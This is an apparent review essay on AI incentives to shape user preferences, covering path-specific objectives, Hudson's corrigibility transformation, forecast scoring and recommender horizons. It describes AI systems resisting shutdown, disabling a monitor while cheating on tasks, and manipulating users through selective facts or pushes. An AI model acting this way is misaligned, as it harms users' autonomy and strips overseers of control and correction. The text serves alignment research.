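Even when all three hold, the AI may gain by finding out faster what the user would have said. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

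### Leaving one path out of the reward

An assistant affects users in many ways, and the principal may want to reward some of them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the world into ordinary variables and *delicate* ones, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Their *path-specific objective* for an action a is

the reward after a, with the delicate variables as they would have been after a default action.

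In one example, an AI wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the AI can shove them into a river. An AI with an ordinary objective shoves the person and collects 10. The path-specific objective treats the person as still standing on the path, so shoving earns nothing and the AI takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the AI starts from the new situation and takes the short path.

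Farquhar and colleagues also made the AI act at random one time in ten. It sometimes shoved the person by accident and then took the short way. With 11 deducted for each shove, its score averaged 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary AI.

The same calculation works for the assistant. The table also includes a clearer explanation, which saves the user time worth 0.3, and the push is assumed to waste time worth 0.5. The path-specific reward is calculated with the probability of preferring plan A fixed at 0.6 throughout.

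| Presentation | Probability that the user then prefers A | Value of time saved | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Clearer explanation | 0.70 | 0.3 | 7.60 | 6.70 |
| Push | 0.95 | −0.5 | 9.05 | 5.90 |

The push earns more of the ordinary reward, but the clearer explanation earns more of the path-specific reward. That explanation still moves the user's preference from 0.60 to 0.70, but the assistant has no reason to seek or avoid this change. Suppose another explanation saved time worth 0.31 but happened to lower the probability to 0.20. The assistant would choose it for the extra 0.01, even though it changes the user's preference far more.

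A simulated recommender showed this kind of accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the preferences users would have had without its influence: simulating a default policy of random recommendations, using a simple rule for how tastes develop by themselves, and keeping preferences as they were at the start. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender caused more because it kept showing users topics they already liked.

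Path-specific rewards are also hard to measure. The principal can give one user the push and another the neutral presentation, but it can't combine the push's effect on a user's time with the neutral presentation's effect on that same user's preference. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so a designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

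### Keeping the AI open to correction

If users discover that the default or the preference model is wrong, they will want to change the AI's goal, but an AI that maximises the old goal has a reason to stop them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest having the AI plan as if its learning process will never change, so that it gains nothing by preventing such a change.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a more general construction. A goal is *corrigible* if it gives the AI no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through channels the developer has designated. The transformation first lets the AI refuse any update at no cost. It then works out Q(s, a₀), the total future reward that the original goal would give for taking action a in state s and refusing updates. The AI receives that amount immediately whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

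reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ if it accepts, or Q(s, a₀) if it refuses.

Hudson illustrates this with an AI that must cross a grid to reach a target. On the direct route it may be asked to shut down, but it can detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, a request arrives half the time on the direct route, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Expected reward under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
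|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the AI takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If the designer forbids it from refusing, it presses the button, since 9 is more than 5. If the designer instead offers a large reward for shutting down, the AI may go back and forth until a request arrives. After the transformation, its best choice is to take the direct route and accept shutdown.

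Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until someone requests an update, the AI performs as well by the original goal as it did before. The proof and the construction rest on several assumptions:

- The original goal must not value the AI's having a particular goal for its own sake.
- The same action must have the same effects on the world whichever goal the AI has, apart from whether an update goes through.
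- Refusing an update must be free, and every other way of preventing one must cost at least a little.
- The AI must care only about its immediate reward, which it receives after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

In practice the developer also has to estimate Q, usually by training a second part of the network, called a critic, to predict it. A critic scored for accuracy has the same incentive to steer as the adviser in a decision market, so Hudson suggests using two critics with zero-sum scoring.

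In a grid with two kinds of shutdown signal, where each signal came 90% of the time, AIs trained on the transformed goal accepted the designated signal in about 90% of runs. The four alternatives, which included large rewards for shutting down, never reached 10%. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop their code from running if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but only 1% of the time with a prompt that described the transformed goal. They still cheated on about 92% of tasks, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The prompt also told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling" it, so the drop in disabling may partly reflect obedience to a direct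 instruction.

For the same reason, the transformation doesn't remove the satisfaction gain. If the original goal is to satisfy the user, Q includes the 3.15 gained from a push, so the transformed assistant still pushes, but it has no reason to stop the developer from correcting it afterwards. Hudson adds that an AI may do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or may block an update by accident.

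### How good is the baseline?

Except for the corrigibility transformation, these methods all reward the AI according to a counterfactual baseline, the preferences people would have had under some default. If the estimate of that baseline responds even slightly to what the AI does, the AI regains part of its incentive to influence people's preferences. Suppose the estimate shifts by a tenth of any change in the user's preference, perhaps because the principal surveys users after they have talked to the assistant. After the push, the estimated probability is 0.635 instead of 0.6. The assistant gains 0.315, a tenth of the original satisfaction gain, and will push whenever it gives up less than that by pushing.

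An AI can also exploit errors that it did nothing to cause. Suppose a recommender chooses among 1,000 posts that the original user would click on equally often, 5% of the time. If the preference model's estimates have a typical error of 1 percentage point, the highest will be around 8.2%, and the recommender will show that post. This is harmless if the errors are random, but if the model consistently overrates posts that make people angry, the recommender will keep showing those and may make its users angrier, even though it gets no reward for doing so.

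Choosing the default also involves value judgments. Without the assistant, a user might have asked a friend, read an advertisement or not thought about the question, and each could have led to a different preference. Even the neutral presentation is hard to define. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the probabilities were the same. The preferences people express also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

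The designer must also decide which variables to protect. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommender earn reward by making users more loyal. They assumed that building loyalty through good service is fine, but someone worried about compulsive use might disagree with that assumption.

A baseline also goes out of date. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that teenagers give more weight to novelty and social approval, and older adults to emotionally meaningful relationships. If users chose between two plans and one in ten switched each year, a record of their present preferences would be right for 90% of them after one year but only 55% after ten. A simulated default can age the imaginary user too, but the more that user's life departs from the real one, the harder the simulation is to check and the less reason the real user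 has to care about its results.

Updating the record regularly to fix this can bring the incentive back. Suppose the assistant delivers a plan in each of two months, and the principal records the user's preference again between them. A push in the first month reduces the assistant's reward by 0.5 with no gain that month, but it raises the second month's expected reward from 6.4 to 9.55. The assistant therefore pushes before the preference is recorded again.

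A path-specific objective avoids this if it evaluates the first month's action using the preferences the user would have had in both months under the default. The push then brings no gain and reduces the reward by 0.5. In the second month, the assistant starts from whatever the user prefers by then, including any change it accidentally caused in the first. Such changes can build up from month to month, and nothing in the reward discourages them.

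## Do these constructions carry over from predicting events to learning preferences?

Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted without the AI. Scoring methods for forecasts don't need such counterfactuals, because the principal bases rewards on outcomes it can observe. These methods would therefore be useful for learning preferences if they also worked when the outcome is a person's preference.

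Hudson mentions human feedback as one use for honest forecasts. A developer training a chatbot can show people two answers to the same question, but an agent acting in the world can take only one action at a time. Hudson suggests judging the other actions by their predicted outcomes. If the predictor steered towards outcomes that were easy to forecast, the developer would train the agent to take predictable actions instead of good ones. The forecasts for untaken actions therefore have to be honest too, so Hudson combines zero-sum scoring with some randomisation.

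In that proposal, the predictor forecasts events, and people then judge those events. Forecasting the preferences themselves raises further problems, which the papers on scoring don't work through. Applying their theorems to the assistant and the two plans goes beyond the published results.

### Drawing the presentation at random

Suppose the principal randomly chooses whether a user gets the neutral presentation or the push. The assistant forecasts the user's preference under each, and the principal divides the assistant's log score by the probability of the presentation drawn. These probabilities cancel in the expected score, as they do in a randomised decision market. An honest assistant's expected score is −0.673 − 0.199, or about −0.872, whether the principal pushes one user in two or one in a thousand. The assistant therefore gains nothing by getting the principal to push more often,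 even though pushed users' preferences are easier to predict.

This burdens users, because the principal has to push some of them. If it pushes 1% of 10,000 users, about 35 people who would have preferred plan B end up preferring plan A. The assistant's scores also become extreme. It loses about 300 points (log 0.05 divided by 0.01) for each pushed user who still prefers B. The principal could leave the push out of the draw, but would then have no honest forecast of the push's effect.

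The principal must also list every way of influencing the user. Ten features with two settings each, such as the tone or the order of the plans, make 1,024 presentations, and the principal must give each one some chance of being drawn. Any feature left to the assistant restores part of its gain from influencing the user. Suppose the assistant can raise the probability that the user prefers plan A from 0.6 to 0.8 by using a warmer tone about A within the neutral script. Its expected score for that script rises by 0.173, and because of the weighting, it gains the full amount however rarely the principal uses the script.

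The user also must not see the forecast, because Boeken and colleagues require it to affect the outcome only through the action. A streaming service that labels a film a "95% match" shows its forecast to the person whose taste it is predicting, so the label becomes part of the presentation.

### A rival who knows the user equally well

If two predictors know the user equally well, zero-sum scoring gives each an expected reward of zero, whichever presentation the user sees. The principal doesn't have to push anyone at random.

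Now suppose the rival knows nothing about the user and always reports 0.5. Its log score is −0.693 whatever happens. The assistant expects to beat it by 0.020 after the neutral presentation and by 0.495 after the push, so the push again gives the assistant the full predictability gain of about 0.47.

An equally informed rival is harder to find for preferences than for public events. Two weather models can use the same satellite data, but a personal assistant learns about its user from months of private conversation. The principal could give a second copy of the model the full record, including what the assistant is about to say. The copy would then foresee the assistant's attempt to influence the user and predict its effect just as well. This may be practical for a company that already stores the conversations, but less so for an assistant marketed on the promise that nobody else can read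 them.

### Asking the same person twice

Boeken and colleagues' divergence payment works without a rival, but it requires at least two independent outcomes from the same distribution. It isn't obvious what those outcomes would be for one person's preference.

The principal could ask the user twice. If the assistant reports p, the true probability is q each time and c is the covariance of the two answers (a measure of how far they move together), the expected charge is

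(p − q)² + c.

If the answers are independent, c is zero, and so is an honest assistant's average charge. If the user remembers and repeats the first answer, c equals q(1 − q). The charge is then 0.24 after the neutral presentation and 0.0475 after the push, so the assistant gains 0.1925 by pushing. If the user repeats the first answer 40% of the time and otherwise answers independently, the assistant gains 40% of that, or 0.077.

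An assistant that can talk to the user between the two questions has an incentive to make the user contradict themselves. If it reports 0.5 and gets the user to reverse the first answer, it receives a reward of 0.25 instead of a penalty.

Research on *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice, suggests that a first answer often does affect a second. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which such swaps changed people's later choices between faces and shifted their voting intentions.

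This doesn't show that people have no preferences. The responses were unfamiliar text that the participants had little stake in, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the manipulation. People would presumably notice if someone swapped their choice of home. But the principal can't assume that repeating one of the quick comparisons used in RLHF gives an independent answer. According to Wu, the usual process also relies on one judgement per pair, so the divergence payment would at least double the number of judgements needed.

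The principal could instead ask two people. If the assistant knows which two, it can gain by making them disagree. For example, if it persuades one to prefer plan A with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and reports 0.5 for both, its expected reward is about 0.20. The principal can remove this incentive by drawing the pair at random from a large group after the assistant has finished talking to everyone. The assistant then forecasts the share of the group that prefers A. That may be enough for a company choosing one plan for all its customers, but it doesn't reward a personal assistant for knowing what a particular customer wants.

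A developer could instead ask a language model that imitates the user, which can be sampled as often as needed. This gives independent answers, but the target becomes the model's preferences rather than the user's. Language models are also unstable judges. When Wu put explicit social pressure on AI judges to abandon their choices, the median rate at which they did so across thirteen models was 91.4%.

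### Honest forecasts can still favour the push

Rewarding the assistant for results would remove the need to score forecasts of the user's preference. But this is circular if the principal measures results by the user's satisfaction, because the assistant can change that satisfaction.

Suppose the principal rewards the assistant for accuracy and also lets it act on what it learns, with the same satisfaction reward as before (10 for plan A and 1 for plan B). The table shows how much an honest assistant gains by choosing the push.

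| Accuracy payment | Gain from accuracy alone | Gain with the satisfaction reward added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log score | 0.47 | 3.62 |
| Zero-sum log score, equally informed rival | 0 | 3.15 |
| Zero-sum log score, rival that always reports 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.62 |
| Divergence payment, independent answers | 0 | 3.15 |
| Divergence payment, second answer repeats the first | 0.19 | 3.34 |

Every row includes the satisfaction gain of 3.15. Choosing the presentation at random doesn't remove this gain if the assistant's forecasts affect the odds. Each extra percentage point of probability on the push gains the assistant 0.0315, while a small enough misreport loses it less than that.

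Giving the choice to the principal instead of the assistant may not help. From honest forecasts, the principal learns that the neutral presentation is worth 6.40 and the push 9.55. A principal who wants satisfied users will choose the push. By Hudson's theorem, the principal takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, which here is the push. The principal has to decide on other grounds that pushing people is unacceptable.

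*Constructive Alignment* proposes such a restriction, a limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, both at each step and in total. A limit of 0.1 on the change in the probability of preferring A would rule out the push. But the assistant would still gain 0.09 for every percentage point it moved the user towards A, so it would move the user the full 10 points and gain 0.9.

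Hudson has wondered whether the idea behind zero-sum scoring, to reward good performance in a situation without rewarding changes to the situation, has uses beyond prediction, but has not found a clear one. One could try using it to remove the satisfaction gain too, by rewarding each of two assistants with the user's rating of its plan minus the user's rating of its rival's, though Hudson doesn't propose this. If both assistants could offer plan A, pushing the user towards A would raise both ratings and benefit neither assistant. But each would still gain by making the user want something that only it could supply, as competing advertisers do. The scheme would also require the user to rate a plan they didn't receive.

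### Separating the predictor from the actor

A developer can also split the system into two parts. One predicts what people want but takes no actions. The other acts and gets its reward from the first part's predictions.

Whether this stops the push depends on what the developer asks the predictor to estimate. If it is how satisfied the user will be after a given presentation, an honest predictor's estimate is 6.40 for neutral and 9.55 for the push, so the actor pushes. If it is how satisfied the user would be with the preferences they had originally, the estimate is 6.40 for both. The second estimate is a counterfactual baseline and is as difficult to make as any other. The split keeps the actor's reward from shaping the predictions, but doesn't by itself remove the satisfaction gain from pushing.

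Everitt and colleagues use the second question in their recommender, which they redesigned to maximise predicted clicks. They suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own, so that the prediction excludes the effects of earlier posts.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a way to test whether a component is behaving as an agent. Experimenters change how its choices affect results and see whether it adopts a different rule. A mouse, for example, changes its route if experimenters change where they usually put the cheese. To test a supposedly disinterested preference predictor, a developer could change how simulated users respond to its forecasts, retrain it and see whether its forecasts change given the same evidence about the users' original tastes. The paper also warns that influence can return through data from past users.

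Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base their design on this separation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor, part of a system called Scientist AI, learns from a fixed dataset. Developers must not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. It can still forecast the effects of its own answers. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate software chooses between them using explicit rules that people can audit.

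Under this training, the predictor gains nothing by making users predictable, because the data that determine its score already exist. Their formal definition of indifference to consequences requires only that the predictor treat alike any futures that are interchangeable given its starting assumptions. In one of their examples, a number moves left or right partly in response to the forecasts. The definition prevents the predictor from driving the number towards a target on the right from every starting point, since it would have to pull equally towards the matching target on the left, but it doesn't prevent the predictor from driving the number towards the midpoint.

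By analogy, if two plans are interchangeable, the predictor can't favour A over B. It could still make every user more certain of whichever plan they already leaned towards, since that treats the plans alike. So this symmetry would not by itself stop the predictor from trying to make users more predictable. The fixed dataset does more to prevent this, by removing the reward for it.

The separate software still has to decide whether to push the user, and the argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor. A guardrail in that software withholds answers that would raise the probability of a specified harm too much. They call specifying the harm a very difficult question, although they argue that the description needn't be perfect. Their safety theorem concerns harms that would take many coordinated errors to bring about, but a gradual drift in people's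 tastes may not require any errors. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, accurate recommendations were enough to cause such a drift.

### What people choose and what they want

All these methods score a forecast against something the principal can observe, such as a click, a rating or an answer to a question. The preference behind that response is not observed, and an AI can change either the response or the preference without changing the other.

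Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer plan A. The assistant phrases its question so that disagreeing feels rude, and 95 say they prefer A, though nobody's preference has changed. Its log score improves exactly as it did after the push. Zero-sum scoring with an informed rival would remove the reward for phrasing the question this way. But the honest forecast would still be 0.95, because the forecast is of what people say, and a principal who relied on their answers would give 35 people a plan they didn't want.

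Bengio and colleagues separate what people say from what is true in their training data. They would record the sentence "Red is the best color" as something a particular person said, not as a fact about colours. The predictor can then treat the statement as evidence about its causes, including the speaker's state of mind. However, they claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false. "This user prefers plan A" may be neither if the user hasn't made up their mind, or if the answer depends on how someone asks.

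Checking the predictor's accuracy may not reveal the problem. Wu trained models to predict human preferences after randomly reversing some of the recorded choices. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were reversed, using the model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, yet the model's scores kept rising with the number of answers. Random reversals are a crude substitute for an assistant's influence. If the influence also affects the choices used for checking, the principal has even less chance of noticing it, because the predictions and the test data will agree.

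Even an accurate record of what someone likes at the time may miss what they want over a longer period. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users sometimes gave favourable ratings to conversations with AI assistants that could undermine people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. The researchers also had a preference model choose among Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to artificial prompts. It sometimes chose a potentially disempowering response over a better one, but it didn't show the strong preference for such responses that raw user ratings would suggest. The researchers warn that training on preferences may not reliably reduce the problem if the data mainly reflect how satisfied users are when they give a rating.

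Farquhar and colleagues had the same difficulty when evaluating their recommender. They couldn't calculate an ideal system's score for comparison because they didn't know what behaviour towards users' preferences would be desirable.

### The incentive question as a research problem

The research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem what to reward when a forecast changes the outcome, but it doesn't cover how an answer would apply to preferences. Another problem on the list is that training can change an AI's goals in response to what it has done, whereas economists usually treat an adviser's goals as fixed. An AI that knows its goals can change this way may act to protect them.

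UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two grants that bear on the problem. One supports Scientist AI. The other goes to the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues, who are modelling how an AI's behaviour adapts to users' preferences over time and studying systems that deliberately forget. Forgetting might make zero-sum scoring easier to use, since an assistant that didn't remember its user would have less of an information advantage over a rival.

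In a third project from the same programme, the statistician John Duchi is leading work with Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

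## Should a learner be barred from every influence on what people want?

A counterfactual baseline removes the reward for changing a person's preferences, whether the change comes from a sales trick or from a good explanation. Yet people go to teachers and therapists partly because they hope to change. A student who asks for help with a dull poem may end up wanting to read more poetry, and a patient who learns what an operation involves may stop wanting it. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Barring all influence would meet only the first requirement.

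The two are hard to tell apart even with data. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days, and preference for AI in personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. AI support had an advantage over human support only among participants who had chosen AI, but talking to an AI also made the other participants more likely to choose it, and they came to think AI more capable of giving support. These changes could be learning from experience or the start of a habit they will regret, and the percentages are consistent with both.

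### Preferences as part of the situation

Carroll and colleagues, who described Alice's diet and Bob's conspiracy theories, offer a formal way to state the problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* consists of

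⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩,

where S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions and Θ the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects the person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. R_θ gives the reward for a step as the person in state θ would judge it. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state after action a, so the AI's actions can change the reward function.

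Bob has two cognitive states. The original Bob values a step with a conspiracy theory at −100, as before, and a step without one at 10. For the convert, the values are 100 and −100. A single step without a theory returns him to his original state. Over five steps, the totals are:

| Who judges the steps | Never show a theory | Always show one |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 50 | −500 |
| Converted Bob | −500 | 500 |
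| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | 300 |

No behaviour is best for both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, and whoever designs the objective has to choose whose judgement counts.

### Eight answers to "whose preferences count?"

They compare eight objectives, and two more of their examples show how the objectives differ. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but will hate being one if his assistant motivates him to become one. In the other, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. The table shows the best policy under each objective, with Bob and the news reader starting in their original states.

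| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
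| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person at each step, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
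| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

The real-time objective, which is close to what recommenders trained on clicks maximise, permits too much. It can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. Suppose someone's original self values being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, while their influenced self values being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing. But the influenced self rates everything higher, so influencing the person gives the AI a reward of 0 for one step and 20 a step after that, compared with 5 a step for leaving them alone. The objective compares the two selves' ratings as if they were on the same scale, and nothing in the person's feedback establishes that they are.

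The final objective is even more permissive, because the original self's objections no longer count once the AI has changed that self. In Bob's case, it favours conversion even with only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of applying RLHF to language models resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Judging everything by the initial preferences doesn't remove the problem. If Bob is a convert when the developer learns his preferences, the system keeps him one and pulls him back if he loses interest. The initial objective can also move someone away from the preferences it serves, as in Derek's case. The assistant satisfies the ambition he started with and leaves him unhappy at every later step. Using the preferences he would have had without the AI doesn't help, because he would have kept the ambition.

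The assistant changes Derek's tastes as a side effect of making him a poet, not in order to earn more. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive for influence, because they ask only whether every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. By that standard, an objective can satisfy the condition on V(x) and still create an incentive for influence.

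The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcomes in the table, but mostly by having the AI do nothing. ParetoUD (short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability") first discards any policy that some version of the person would rate below inaction. Among the rest, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. It does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can talk Taylor into either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Such agreement may be rare. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always passes the test, so in real settings ParetoUD would often recommend only inaction.

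The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but it gives no help with picking.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues argue that no general formula, and so no ninth objective, can get every case right from the numbers alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she then wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

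These are Bob's numbers, and the transitions are the same too, so any objective that leaves Bob alone leaves Diana on the couch. Many people would want different treatment for the two. (Carroll and colleagues are cautious about Diana. They mark leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, since she may have a right not to be bothered.)

The argument depends on facts that the model's numbers leave out, as the paper acknowledges. The model does not include whether Diana hired the trainer for this purpose or what Bob thinks about being converted. The formalism does not explicitly represent such *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about how one's own preferences change. A richer description could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but the developer would have to get the extra information from people whom the system may already be influencing.

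Letting the original Bob object more strongly would not help either. If he valued his first theory at −1,000 instead of −100, the real-time objective would still favour converting him for any horizon of 13 steps or more. He could choose a more extreme figure for longer horizons, but converted Bob could do the same, and this could go on indefinitely.

### How far ahead should the AI look?

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the AI adds up reward. Some researchers had advised developers to keep it short so that the AI has no reason to change people for the sake of later reward. Others had found cases where influencing people increases reward within a single step, or where the influence disappears when the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

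Planning further ahead makes more kinds of influence possible. A system that looks three steps ahead can't learn to carry out a persuasion plan that takes ten steps.

A longer horizon also gives the AI more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing someone. Showing Bob his first theory earns the system −100 instead of 10, a one-time loss of 110. Each later step then earns 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90. Two later steps more than make up the loss, so converting him yields more total reward over any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a world with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than is possible without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change.

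The third effect works the other way, since a longer horizon can reveal harms that a short one misses. A recommender that optimizes only the next step shows clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. Looking further ahead takes that loss into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Because these effects can combine, lengthening and shortening the horizon may both be unsafe. In one constructed example, influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 per step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who lengthened a recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait could also make it long enough that addicting users would increase the recommender's total reward.

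A developer may also misjudge the horizon, because a recommender that chooses one video at a time can still end up optimizing over a whole session. Suppose it picks each video by predicting how long the user's whole session will last, as YouTube's did in 2016. After each deployment, the developer retrains the predictions on sessions that the recommender shaped, and the next version picks the videos that led to the longest sessions. If the predictions are accurate and conditions are stable, this loop converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. The effective horizon is therefore the period the metric covers, here a whole session.

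### Original preferences or later ones?

The case for protecting people's original preferences rests on consent. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for junk food, and only Alice as she was at the start could consent to its help. An AI can influence her later self to approve of what it does, but it can't influence an instruction she gave before it began helping.

Barring every influence would harm people who would have been glad to change. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a developer learns his preferences for a therapy chatbot. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would soon have begun to question them. Asking him again later may not help, since by then he may want to stay as he is. Also, if Armstrong is right that people form preferences partly by answering questions, then on many subjects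 they have no original preference to protect.

An alternative is to accept the changes that people would endorse on reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider aiming at what a person would want if they knew more or had thought harder. This suits the patient who changes their mind after learning what the operation involves. On this view, the patient has discovered what they wanted all along, and the AI can help them do so.

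But some changes in preference aren't discoveries. People practise an art form in order to come to love it, or adapt their wishes to an oppressive situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in both cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so asking what the person would want with more information doesn't settle which to serve.

*Constructive Alignment* would have the AI limit how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish to have revised. This detects regret, but successful manipulation leaves none. Alice is content with her diet, and Bob, once converted, would approve of everything the system did to him. The same problem arises in research on real conversations. The labelling instructions in *Who's in Charge?* list signs that an AI has distorted someone's values, such as the user later feeling "talked into" a moral position, and require explicit evidence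 that the user links the regret to the AI. This requirement guards against blaming the AI for every change of heart, but a user who never regrets the change provides no such evidence.

Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out Bob's conversion. It would also rule out nudging Diana, who objects whenever she is tired, so it is nearly as restrictive as ParetoUD. Another possible test is whether the person chose to begin the process that changed them and could have stopped it. A student who signs up for a course and may drop out has more control than a viewer whose recommender shows a little more of one subject each day. This test seems closer to the difference between Bob and Diana, at least if she hired the trainer. But it would also rule out much of an ordinary upbringing, because children don't choose how they are raised.

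### Influence through accurate information

A designer might regulate only what the AI does to beliefs, to avoid judging preferences. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that the expected factual error in each belief that shapes a person's preferences must not increase. The rule covers factual mistakes, not moral disagreements. One advantage is that an outsider can often check a factual claim without deciding what the user ought to want. The paper's researchers had also found that correcting students' mistaken beliefs about education changed their preferences about it, which is the kind of influence a tutor should be free to have.

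An assistant can bias what a user wants while saying only true things. Suppose plans A and B have three advantages each, the user knows none of them, and the assistant mentions only A's. The user's beliefs become more accurate, but the user now leans towards A only because the assistant left out B's advantages. An assistant that gets more reward when users prefer A would learn to select facts this way.

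The rule also misses influence that doesn't pass through factual beliefs, such as a growing attachment to a chatbot. And the developer would need to measure beliefs separately from preferences, but Carroll and colleagues point out that existing methods of learning rewards don't distinguish the two. For example, if a user stops clicking on an advertisement after learning that its claim is false, the method records this as a change in what the user wants.

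### Dropping preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI should stop using preferences as the target because it is hard to choose among a person's changing preferences. They say people construct preferences from more basic values and reasons, and two people may prefer the same plan for different reasons that would later lead them to prefer different plans. They propose that an AI instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means acting as a good assistant would. It would admit when it didn't know what the user wanted, help with hard choices without claiming to know the best option, and refuse to harm others.

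Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something like this. The people who compare answers for RLHF usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they want for themselves, and their choices serve as evidence about those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't object to learning a reward function from such judgements for narrow tasks.

This approach has an advantage in the cases above, because a human assistant doesn't need a theory of which Alice is the true one to see that talking her out of her health worries would be a betrayal. But under the ideal, a good assistant also lets people's values grow through "normatively acceptable" exploration and reflection, without manipulating or restricting them. Someone still has to decide which changes in values are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave this to negotiation among everyone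 affected, so their proposal changes who decides and by what process, but doesn't specify what they should decide.

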